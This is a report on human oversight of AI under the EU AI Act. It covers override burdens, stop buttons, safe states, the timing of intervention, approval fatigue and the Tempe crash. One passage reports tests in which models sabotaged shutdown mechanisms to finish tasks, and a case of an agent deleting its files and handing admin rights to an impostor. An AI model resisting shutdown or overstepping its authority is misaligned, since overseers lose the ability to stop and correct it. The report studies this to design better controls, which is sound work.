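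A recruiter with full authority may still not feel free to use it. Sterz and colleagues point out that if she has to file a report for each override but not for each confirmation, she may let a doubtful rejection stand because she can't easily explain her objection. At ten minutes per report, sixty overrides would take her ten hours. But an employer needs some record of overrides, and Punzi and colleagues ask providers how their software logs and traces them. The software could log overrides automatically and also ask for a short reason for a sample of confirmations, so that disagreeing takes little more work than agreeing.

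An overseer's other duties can also discourage her from overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates but is responsible for preventing unfairness. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by adding people who appear less suitable, her two duties conflict. The employer could give the oversight to a colleague who isn't responsible for filling the post. Article 14 doesn't require this, and the condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent in the Act.

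Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the Act for its lack of provisions on organisational oversight. They note that overseers may have too little time or knowledge to challenge a recommendation. Article 26(2) partly addresses this criticism by requiring that overseers have "the necessary support", but it sets no minimum time or maximum caseload.

The conditions also matter for blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, enough information and self-control. A recruiter who can't stop a rejection therefore isn't morally responsible for failing to stop it, even if the employer has named her as the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The account by Sterz and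 colleagues concerns moral responsibility, and a court may apply different rules to legal liability.

An authority that only checked whether the software had an override button would miss most of these problems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. For recruitment software, a tester could add twenty fictitious applicants whose CVs the software is known to misread, and count how many of the resulting rejections the recruiter stops. The test should use the employer's real deadlines, approval rules and reporting forms, since these may prevent her from acting.

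Langer and colleagues warn that results from one setting may not carry over to another. A provider can't repeat the test at every customer's office, so it would have to choose a few realistic workplaces and state in the instructions which conditions the override depends on. The method also works better for misread CVs than for unfair rankings, because the tester knows what a CV contains, while people can reasonably disagree about which ranking is fair.

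## The duty to enable intervention and a safe stop

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Overriding a decision corrects only one result and leaves the system running. If an update makes recruitment software misread every CV laid out in two columns, a recruiter who can only override decisions has to reverse hundreds of rejections while new ones keep arriving.

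### Intervening and interrupting

Sterz and colleagues write that item (d) concerns modifying the output and item (e) concerns stopping the operation. AESIA likewise reads item (e) as going further than item (d), because item (e) requires a way to deactivate the system.

Both descriptions omit the first half of item (e). Someone who *intervenes in the operation* changes how the system works while it keeps running. A recruiter might pause automatic rejections for one vacancy, cap the number the software sends per hour, or switch it from sending rejections to proposing them. Someone who *interrupts* the system stops it. Several steps can lie between the two. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers let people slow an agent down, pause it, isolate it, terminate it, or redirect it without ending the whole task.

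As in item (d), the "or" between the two verbs leaves open whether the provider or the overseer chooses. A recruiter who can only stop the whole system must halt forty vacancies to protect the applicants for one, and may hesitate too long. If she can only pause single vacancies, she can't contain a fault without knowing which ones it affects. A provider should therefore supply both options unless it has a good reason to leave one out.

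### What counts as "a similar procedure"

The stop can be a physical button, a command on a screen or a short series of steps, and AESIA accepts a mechanism, a procedure or both. But a procedure has to be *similar* to a stop button, and engineering practice helps show what counts as similar. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares the legal rules for halting escalators, chemical plants, trains and AI systems. It cites ISO 13850, an international standard for machinery, under which a single human action starts an emergency stop and the stop overrides all other functions.

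Article 14 doesn't refer to this standard, and recruitment software hardly needs a physical stop button. But a stop procedure should still share the standard's main features. The overseer should be able to start it herself whenever the system is running, and the system should not be able to keep running once she has.

A form that asks the provider's helpdesk to switch the software off would fail this test, because whoever submits it can only request a stop. The passenger alarm on a modern train works in a similar way. If someone pulls it between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to continue to the next platform, which is sensible on a railway because people can get out safely there.

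The alarm also shows why a stop procedure must give feedback. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. If recruitment software takes two minutes to halt, the screen should confirm at once that the software has received the command.

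### Why switching off the power is not enough

Perez points out that the Act doesn't define "safe state" or explain how a system reaches one. A workable definition is a condition in which the halted system does not itself create unacceptable danger.

Machinery standards have long distinguished between ways of stopping. Under IEC 60204-1, a category 0 stop removes power immediately, while a category 1 stop first brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A robot arm that loses power immediately may drop what it is holding, but it can lose power without harm if it sets the object down first.

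A system that has stopped may still be unsafe. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

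Software can also stop in an unsafe state. Suppose the employer cuts power to the server while it is sending 1,900 rejections. Only some applicants will have received theirs, and the log may not show which ones. A safe halt would complete or cancel the message in progress, hold the rest and record where the software stopped.

Before selling the system, the provider has to work out how an overseer can intervene and stop it safely. As Perez explains, the provider must use its technical documentation to assess the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, and must describe those measures in the instructions for use. A useful description of the stop would cover the state the system ends up in, how long it takes to get there, what keeps running, and what the overseer must do next.

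### A duty written for running systems

Item (e) fits human-on-the-loop oversight more directly than any other item on the list. A person can interrupt only a system that would otherwise continue, and a stop button is most useful when the system doesn't wait for anyone between steps. Baum and Laux's definition of the person on the loop also includes the power to act on the process as well as on its outputs.

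If a recruiter has to confirm every rejection, she can already prevent all of them by doing nothing. A stop still adds something in three situations:

- Several recruiters use the software. One of them notices the fault and stops confirming, but her colleagues continue to approve bad rejections until someone halts the software for all of them.
- The recruiter has confirmed 200 rejections that are still waiting to go out. Her approval has opened the gate, and only a stop can hold them back.
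- The software does things that need no approval, such as deleting old applications or passing scores to another program.

For a simple tool with one user and no side effects, the qualifier "appropriate and proportionate" allows a modest solution, such as a setting that disables the ranking.

### Whether a stop comes in time

A stop prevents the harm from a faulty output only if the system has halted before that output takes effect. Counting from the moment the system produces the output, the condition is:

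> time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to halt < time until the output takes effect

The time to halt depends on the design, and in many cases the right-hand side does too, because the provider can build in a delay. The other three terms depend on the overseer, her working conditions and the interface.

Operators can see an alarm and still miss the real problem. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signalled high pressure, but the operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate. A release of toxic gas killed four workers.

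Deciding to intervene can be the slowest step. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transport authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The time people take to decide can therefore vary widely even with the same machine, though two incidents are little evidence that the campaign made the difference.

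The two examples below use invented figures.

| | Payments, official on call | Payments, official arrives at 8 am | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 20 min | 600 min | 2 s |
| Time to decide | 45 min | 45 min | 3 s |
| Time to act | 5 min | 5 min | 1 s |
| Time to halt | 10 min | 10 min | 0.2 s |
| Total | 80 min | 660 min | 6.2 s |
| Time until effect | 480 min | 480 min | 1 s |
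| In time? | Yes | No | No |

#### Benefit payments released overnight

A benefits office's software calculates 6,000 payments at 10 pm, and they go out at 6 am unless someone stops them. After an update, it calculates too little for 400 families. An official on call who receives an alert can stop the payments with more than six hours to spare. If nobody is on call, an official first sees the alert at 8 am, two hours after the payments went out.

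The stop function is identical in both cases, so the difference comes from staffing. The office could pay for an on-call service, or the provider could move the release to 10 am. Moving it would leave 720 minutes, and an official who arrived at eight would finish an hour before the release.

If the provider instead writes in the instructions that someone must be on call, the office might ignore that requirement. *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether the general duty to follow instructions obliges deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms. This doubt has some force when instructions are vague or demand a whole new organisation, but much less when they simply require one person to be available at night. The provider can avoid this dispute by building the later release into the software.

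#### A grid controller acting within a second

An AI system protects an electricity grid from overload by disconnecting districts. A faulty sensor falsely reports an overload, and one second later 5,000 households lose power. The operator needs 6.2 seconds to halt the system. A quicker way to halt it wouldn't help, because the operator takes more than one second just to notice the problem.

The condition applies to each output separately, however, so a stop that is too late for the first output may be in time for later ones. If the controller wrongly disconnects another district every two seconds, power fails in the first three districts after one, three and five seconds. The operator's stop prevents the fourth disconnection, but 15,000 households have already lost power. If the provider limits the controller to one disconnection every ten seconds, the same stop limits the outage to 5,000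 households.

People can often control a very fast action only by setting limits of this kind beforehand. A separate device could also halt the controller automatically after an implausible series of disconnections and then call the operator. Perez argues that such a design is sometimes the safest. But it can't replace the operator's own stop under item (e), which requires that natural persons be able to interrupt the system. The device would also miss any fault its designers hadn't thought of.

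### Three systems that are hard to stop

#### When a sudden halt is dangerous

If an AI system controls the temperature of a chemical reactor, cutting the system's power could leave a cooling valve closed while the reaction continues to produce heat. As Perez describes, process plants therefore shut down in a fixed order, and engineers commonly design the equipment so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards a safe condition. Cutting the power is safe in plants designed this way.

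An orderly shutdown takes time, which makes the timing condition harder to meet. If the reactor needs 40 minutes to cool down and the pressure becomes dangerous in 15, an orderly shutdown would finish too late.

One solution is to stop the AI system without immediately stopping the plant. Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers can stop "the system", meaning the AI system. The operator could disconnect it within a second and hand the reactor to conventional controls, which start emergency cooling and then shut the plant down in the proper order. This works only if those controls are independent of the AI system and ready to take over. The provider also has to judge the safe state by the reactor's condition, because a program can stop cleanly and still leave a valve in a dangerous position.

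If a system cannot be stopped safely in some phase of operation, the provider has to rely on the words "appropriate and proportionate". It should then be able to show why stopping would be more dangerous than continuing and how the operator can intervene instead.

#### When the service must continue

The official who halts the overnight payments protects 400 families from being underpaid, but if she stops the whole release, 6,000 families receive nothing on the day their rent is due. Human oversight has to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety, so a benefits system that has stopped all payments is hardly in a safe state.

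Intervening is better here than interrupting the system. If the software lets her hold payments by category, she can withhold those for families with several children and release the others. If she can't identify the affected cases, the office needs another way to pay. It could send existing recipients last month's amount and correct the difference later. New claimants have no earlier amount, so staff would have to assess their claims by hand. At half an hour each, 300 new claims would take 150 hours, or about two days for ten officials.

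AESIA's guide combines the two needs by requiring immediate deactivation "without prejudice to" a business continuity plan that restores the process. Without such a plan, an office's officials will be afraid to use the stop button. The office is responsible for most of the plan, because the provider can't supply ten trained officials. But the provider can make the plan possible, for example by ensuring that staff can still open the files and see which cases are pending after the AI stops.

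#### When an agent's actions remain

Suppose an AI recruitment agent starts running at nine o'clock. By ten it has sent 120 rejections, booked 15 interviews and asked three applicants' current employers for references. It has also scheduled 60 more rejections in the mail system for eleven. If the recruiter presses stop at ten, that does not undo the 138 completed actions, and whether the 60 scheduled rejections go out depends on whether the stop also covers the mail system.

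Perez identifies at least six places at which someone can halt an agent. Four of them show the problem:

| What the stop acts on | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | New instructions from the model | Instructions it has already issued |
| The agent's access to one tool, such as email | Its use of that tool | The agent may try another tool or route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | This copy of the agent | Tasks already scheduled in other systems; the program can start again elsewhere |
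| The power supply | All local activity | Effects in other systems; the log may be damaged |

For an employer, the most useful way to stop an agent is often to cut off its access to its tools, because the agent acts through them. The employer usually controls that access, even if another company runs the model. The stop must cover every tool at once and hold any emails waiting to be sent. It must also leave the log intact, because the recruiter needs it to find the 138 actions she may have to correct.

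*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that traditional means of intervention will work. A kill switch triggered by certain events requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. Returning to an earlier "safe state" may be impossible once the agent has taken irreversible actions. The first objection applies more to automatic switches than to a person with a stop button, who can react to something nobody predicted. But that person may struggle to notice the problem, since agents can produce steps faster than people can review them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns. The second objection is right about completed actions, but a stop can still prevent further ones, such as sending more emails.

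Item (e) requires a halt but doesn't mention undoing earlier actions, which falls under the power to reverse outputs in item (d). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* connects the two by saying that whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs should also reverse its effects there when necessary. This is a sensible guide to what "safe" should mean for an agent, though it is not a rule of EU law. At a minimum, the halted agent should leave a list of completed, pending and cancelled actions.

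An agent might also resist being stopped. Perez reports tests by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above the user's. These situations were artificial, and in a benchmark with realistic, harmless scenarios the rate was about 16%, among the lowest for any type of misbehaviour it measured.

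Either figure is too high for a provider to rely on the model to obey. A model can only produce requests, such as a request to send an email, and a conventional program carries them out. The stop should therefore act on that program and its access rights, where the model can't change the stop. The stop should also check who is giving the command. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

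The company that must provide the stop may not control every part needed for it, for example if it sells another firm's agent under its own name and that firm still operates the model. The Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but Perez notes that the provision doesn't cover what they owe each other when someone must stop the system. Employers buying agents now should therefore write the stop, and a test of it, into the contract. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, contracts are the main place to settle whether a human fallback is real.

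Even a stop function that works perfectly doesn't help against an irreversible action that takes effect within seconds. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers sort an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those that need human confirmation and those that are irreversible, and expects the technical standards to let deployers adjust the boundary. Providers can use the timing condition to identify which irreversible actions need approval, namely those that would take effect before anyone could halt the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* concludes that deployers may have to set such limits in advance, but that Article 14 also obliges providers to design for them if reacting to a running agent isn't effective enough.

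### The deployer's duty to suspend use

Item (e) gives the overseer a technical ability but doesn't settle who may order a halt or on what evidence. That gap matters in practice. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. Incidents of economic and social harm, such as those from biased risk scores, mostly lacked legal or institutional authority. Public reports probably underrepresent successful stops, because a system halted in time may cause nothing worth reporting. But the pattern suggests that a stop button alone would do little for recruitment software if nobody felt entitled to use it.

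Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to suspect a risk must suspend use of the system and report the matter. This is human-in-command oversight, because the deployer is deciding whether to use the system at all.

One kind of stop can follow the other. Suppose a recruiter sees the rejection rate jump on Tuesday and presses the stop button. The software has failed to load a file, and she restarts it an hour later. She could stop it without suspecting a lasting risk or reporting to an authority. On Thursday, the head of personnel learns from an internal review that the software rejects applicants over fifty far more often than equally qualified younger ones, although everyone has followed the instructions. Restarting the software would not correct this, and the employer has to suspend its use, including in departments where no recruiter has noticed a problem.

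Neither power can replace the other. An organisation that needs two days to consult its lawyers can't stop a payment run at 3 am. An overseer can, but she may lack the authority to keep the software off for six months or to pay for a replacement.

The duty to suspend also applies only to risks from use in accordance with the instructions, so an employer that has ignored them must first correct its own use under Article 26(1). Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the employer has no independent means of finding the risks that remain. This is largely true of the software's inner workings, but the employer knows whom it has hired and rejected, and may discover unequal results before the provider does.

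When an employer suspends its use of the software, other employers may continue to run it. The provider may have to disable, withdraw or recall the software, and authorities can order corrective measures, withdrawal or recall. But no public authority has the power to operate the stop function that Article 14 requires.

The Act doesn't specify when use may resume, but the most natural reading of Article 26(5) is that the suspension lasts as long as the reason for it. On that reading, an employer that stopped using its software because of age discrimination would need evidence that the provider had removed the cause, not just a promise of an update. Aviation has a clearer procedure. After regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the US authority specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again, and lifted its ban in November 2020.

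## How well people approve, monitor and intervene

An overseer who can refuse, override or stop a system still has to notice that something is wrong and decide to act. Most experiments on this concern people who approve or use individual outputs. The main evidence on people who watch a system while it runs comes from accident reports and data on how programmers supervise AI agents.

Whether oversight works depends partly on its goal. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, she finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. *Synergy* also requires her to leave good outputs alone, ideally so that she and the system together do better than either would alone. A recruiter who reversed all 1,900 rejections would correct every mistaken one, but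 she would also reverse any correct ones, and the employer would gain nothing from using the software.

### Approving each output

Human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, according to Green and Chen (2019), cited by Gaube and colleagues. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while content creation tasks showed gains. There also tended to be losses where the AI was better than the person, and gains where it wasn't.

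If this pattern holds for hiring, a recruiter's changes are more likely to make results worse as the software gets better. But the meta-analysis measured synergy, which is the hardest of the three goals to achieve. A recruiter could lower average accuracy a little and still prevent the few mistakes that would do the most harm, and Article 14 aims to prevent harm.

#### Hiring and lending professionals

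Later work tested people who make such decisions for a living. For the Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers knew how well each had performed.

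In summer 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

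Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

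Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their frequent overrides did not stop the generic AI's bias.

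In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants gave some reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A recruiter who reverses a rejection usually has the same problem, because she doesn't find out how the applicants she turned down would have done.

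Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants could adjust a recommendation. They were less likely to do so when it contained a large error than when it contained a small one, and their adjustments to large errors tended to be smaller. This happened whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Overseers who behave this way give little protection against serious harm.

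An AI's mistakes can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

#### Approval fatigue

The professionals in the Commission's experiment made only 12 choices each. Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command, so programmers who use them may face hundreds of requests in a session. "Approval fatigue" is the tendency to stop paying close attention to such requests.

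Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

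The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work might take more care. Testers who got through fifty requests may also have been fast clickers from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. In real use, people approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but together with the experiment it suggests that many people click without reading.

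The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users see far fewer plans than permission requests. Some rejections surely reflect taste rather than a mistake in the plan, but people seem to use their judgement more when they get fewer requests and can understand them. One risk of approving plans is that people may trust them too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

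People without a software background did much better in a short experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

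- They approved or refused every action.
- An AI model reviewed every action for them.
- They set a rule in advance for each of four types of action: "allow", "ask" or "never".

The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% in the group that approved every action. The rules were meant to settle decisions in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

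The gap between 60% in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's probably has several causes. Yan's participants saw 18 requests, and more than a third of the actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. Yan also described each action without technical language. A recruiter confirming 1,900 rejections, perhaps a few dozen of them wrong, is closer to Anthropic's testers in the number of cases and the rarity of errors, though a CV is easier to read than a command.

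Poorly worded requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine even if the script contains harmful code.

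Practitioners give similar explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), interviewees and survey participants described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Agents are also designed to try another approach after a refusal, so a user who says no may soon get a new request for much the same thing.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* concludes that an approval step a person passes routinely provides no oversight. That is slightly too strong, since about one tester in twenty still refused the dangerous command after fifty requests. But an employer that relied on its recruiter to catch most of the software's mistakes would need a much higher success rate.

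### Watching a system that rarely fails

A person who monitors a system has to stay alert while nothing happens, though she doesn't have to click through hundreds of requests. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the central one, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skills and situational awareness she needs to step in, so she is least prepared when she is most needed.

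Suppose a recruiter has read CVs every day for ten years when her employer introduces software to read them for her. At first she spots its mistakes easily, because she knows what a good application looks like. Three years later, she has read few CVs since the software arrived, and doesn't know this year's applicants well enough to notice when it misjudges them. Her successor may never have learned to assess a CV without the software. Both of them get only the cases the software can't handle, which are harder than the ones recruiters used to practise on.

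Attention declines too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that on-the-loop oversight depends on vigilance, which Parasuraman and Riley showed in 1997 to decay. A related problem is *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so human oversight can become less effective as a system becomes more reliable.

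#### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber was driving itself through Tempe at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it, and could brake or steer at any time. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera that filmed the operator:

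| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian, but never correctly identifies her as one |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 s | Last chance to stop the car in time by braking fully |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer away |

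According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. That was probably enough time to intervene. The streetlights were bright enough, and nothing blocked the view. The operator had the power to intervene but didn't use it in time because she wasn't watching the road.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had trained for at least three weeks, including exercises with pedestrian dummies, and had since completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber prohibited phones at the wheel and required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

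The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber's precautions. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one so that it could test more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, yet they still identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

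Uber had also designed its system to depend on the operator to cover for the automation's limits in an emergency, which left few safeguards if her attention failed. The system wouldn't brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking because their radar might interfere with Uber's own.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in the car and kept the factory-fitted safety systems on. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the gaze monitoring began to address the failures of oversight. One crash can't show how often operators fail to supervise, and the NTSB gives no figures on how well the new measures worked. But the case shows that training, a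 clear rule and a working brake are not enough if nobody checks whether the operator is paying attention.

### How people supervise AI agents

People who use AI agents often move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found this shift in Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve every action unless they changed the settings. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with all actions approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

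Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, that is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

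The interruptions make this reading plausible, because users who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But the data don't show how many harmful actions users missed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which may be unrelated to risk. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from growing trust.

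People were also less involved in complex tasks. In Anthropic's data on other companies' use of its models, they had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agent can partly compensate by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps the agent hand decisions over to people, but only when it recognises a problem.

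Most of these are not high-risk systems under the AI Act. Claude Code is used overwhelmingly to write software. In Anthropic's wider data, nearly half of the agent actions were also software engineering, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. A programmer who misses a mistake often suffers the consequences herself and can usually restore an earlier version of the code, whereas a mistake missed by a recruiter harms the applicant, and the recruiter may never hear of it. The agent data are therefore good evidence of how people cope with many requests, but much weaker evidence of how well a recruiter or a benefits official would protect someone else.

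### Whether oversight rules protect weak systems

Some critics conclude that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green argued in a 2022 article, which Wilson and colleagues quote, that such rules for government algorithms assume without evidence that people can oversee the algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules don't protect anyone but still make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it and avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

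The experiment reported on Oxford Law Blogs gives this argument some support. Keeping a person in the loop made people more willing to use automated recommendations, but the final predictions were, if anything, slightly less accurate. A benefits office could therefore win acceptance for poor software by promising that an official checks every decision.

Wilson and colleagues call this kind of promise "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They object partly to the word "loop". In a robot, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors, so a person can join a real circuit. A hiring decision has no such circuit, so they suggest asking what effect the person has and what the evidence for it is. They consider the phrase probably humanwashing if the person has no evident effect.

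They also argue that the GDPR gives companies a reason to claim human involvement, because its rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing. The *SCHUFA* judgment has weakened that reason, but companies still have an incentive to reassure customers and the public.

Oversight has worked in some cases. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice and people who took over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations. Yan's participants blocked more than half of the overreaching actions when they had to approve each action. The results vary so much that the design of the task and the working conditions must matter, and a provider or an employer can change both.

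*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that developers add pauses at important points and help overseers catch up on what the agent is doing. It also proposes that employers rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice in doing the task themselves. For hiring and lending, Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear guidance on when to override, feedback on results, and a review of overrides, because overrides can introduce bias.

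Most of these proposals for improving oversight are sensible but unproven, and some obvious ones have failed. In one experiment, people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of using it. Training didn't prevent Uber's fatal self-driving crash either, although the operator had practised reacting to pedestrians.

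Testing is the strongest part of the reply because it can reveal bad oversight whatever the cause. Langer and colleagues suggest experiments that compare different oversight designs for the same system. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it chose in hindsight as the best possible. An employer could avoid this by setting a pass mark before the test, such as requiring its recruiter to stop at least 15 of 20 planted mistakes. If she stops three, the employer has to change the arrangement or stop claiming that she protects applicants. Green's criticism is hard to answer without a test of this kind.

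### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here compares approval of each output with monitoring on the same task, with the same errors and similar people. Yan's experiment comes closest, but it compared individual approval with review by an AI model and with rules set in advance. It had no group that watched the agent work and could interrupt it. Anthropic's figures on experienced users describe people who chose to monitor, so the figures can't show what would have happened if those people had kept approving each action.

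The existing results also can't be compared directly. The approval experiments measure the share of bad outputs that people catch, while the Tempe report describes one failure in detail and doesn't count the times operators intervened successfully. These sources therefore don't show whether approval or monitoring protects people better. There is even less evidence on human-in-command oversight, since none of the studies tests how well managers decide whether to introduce or withdraw a system.

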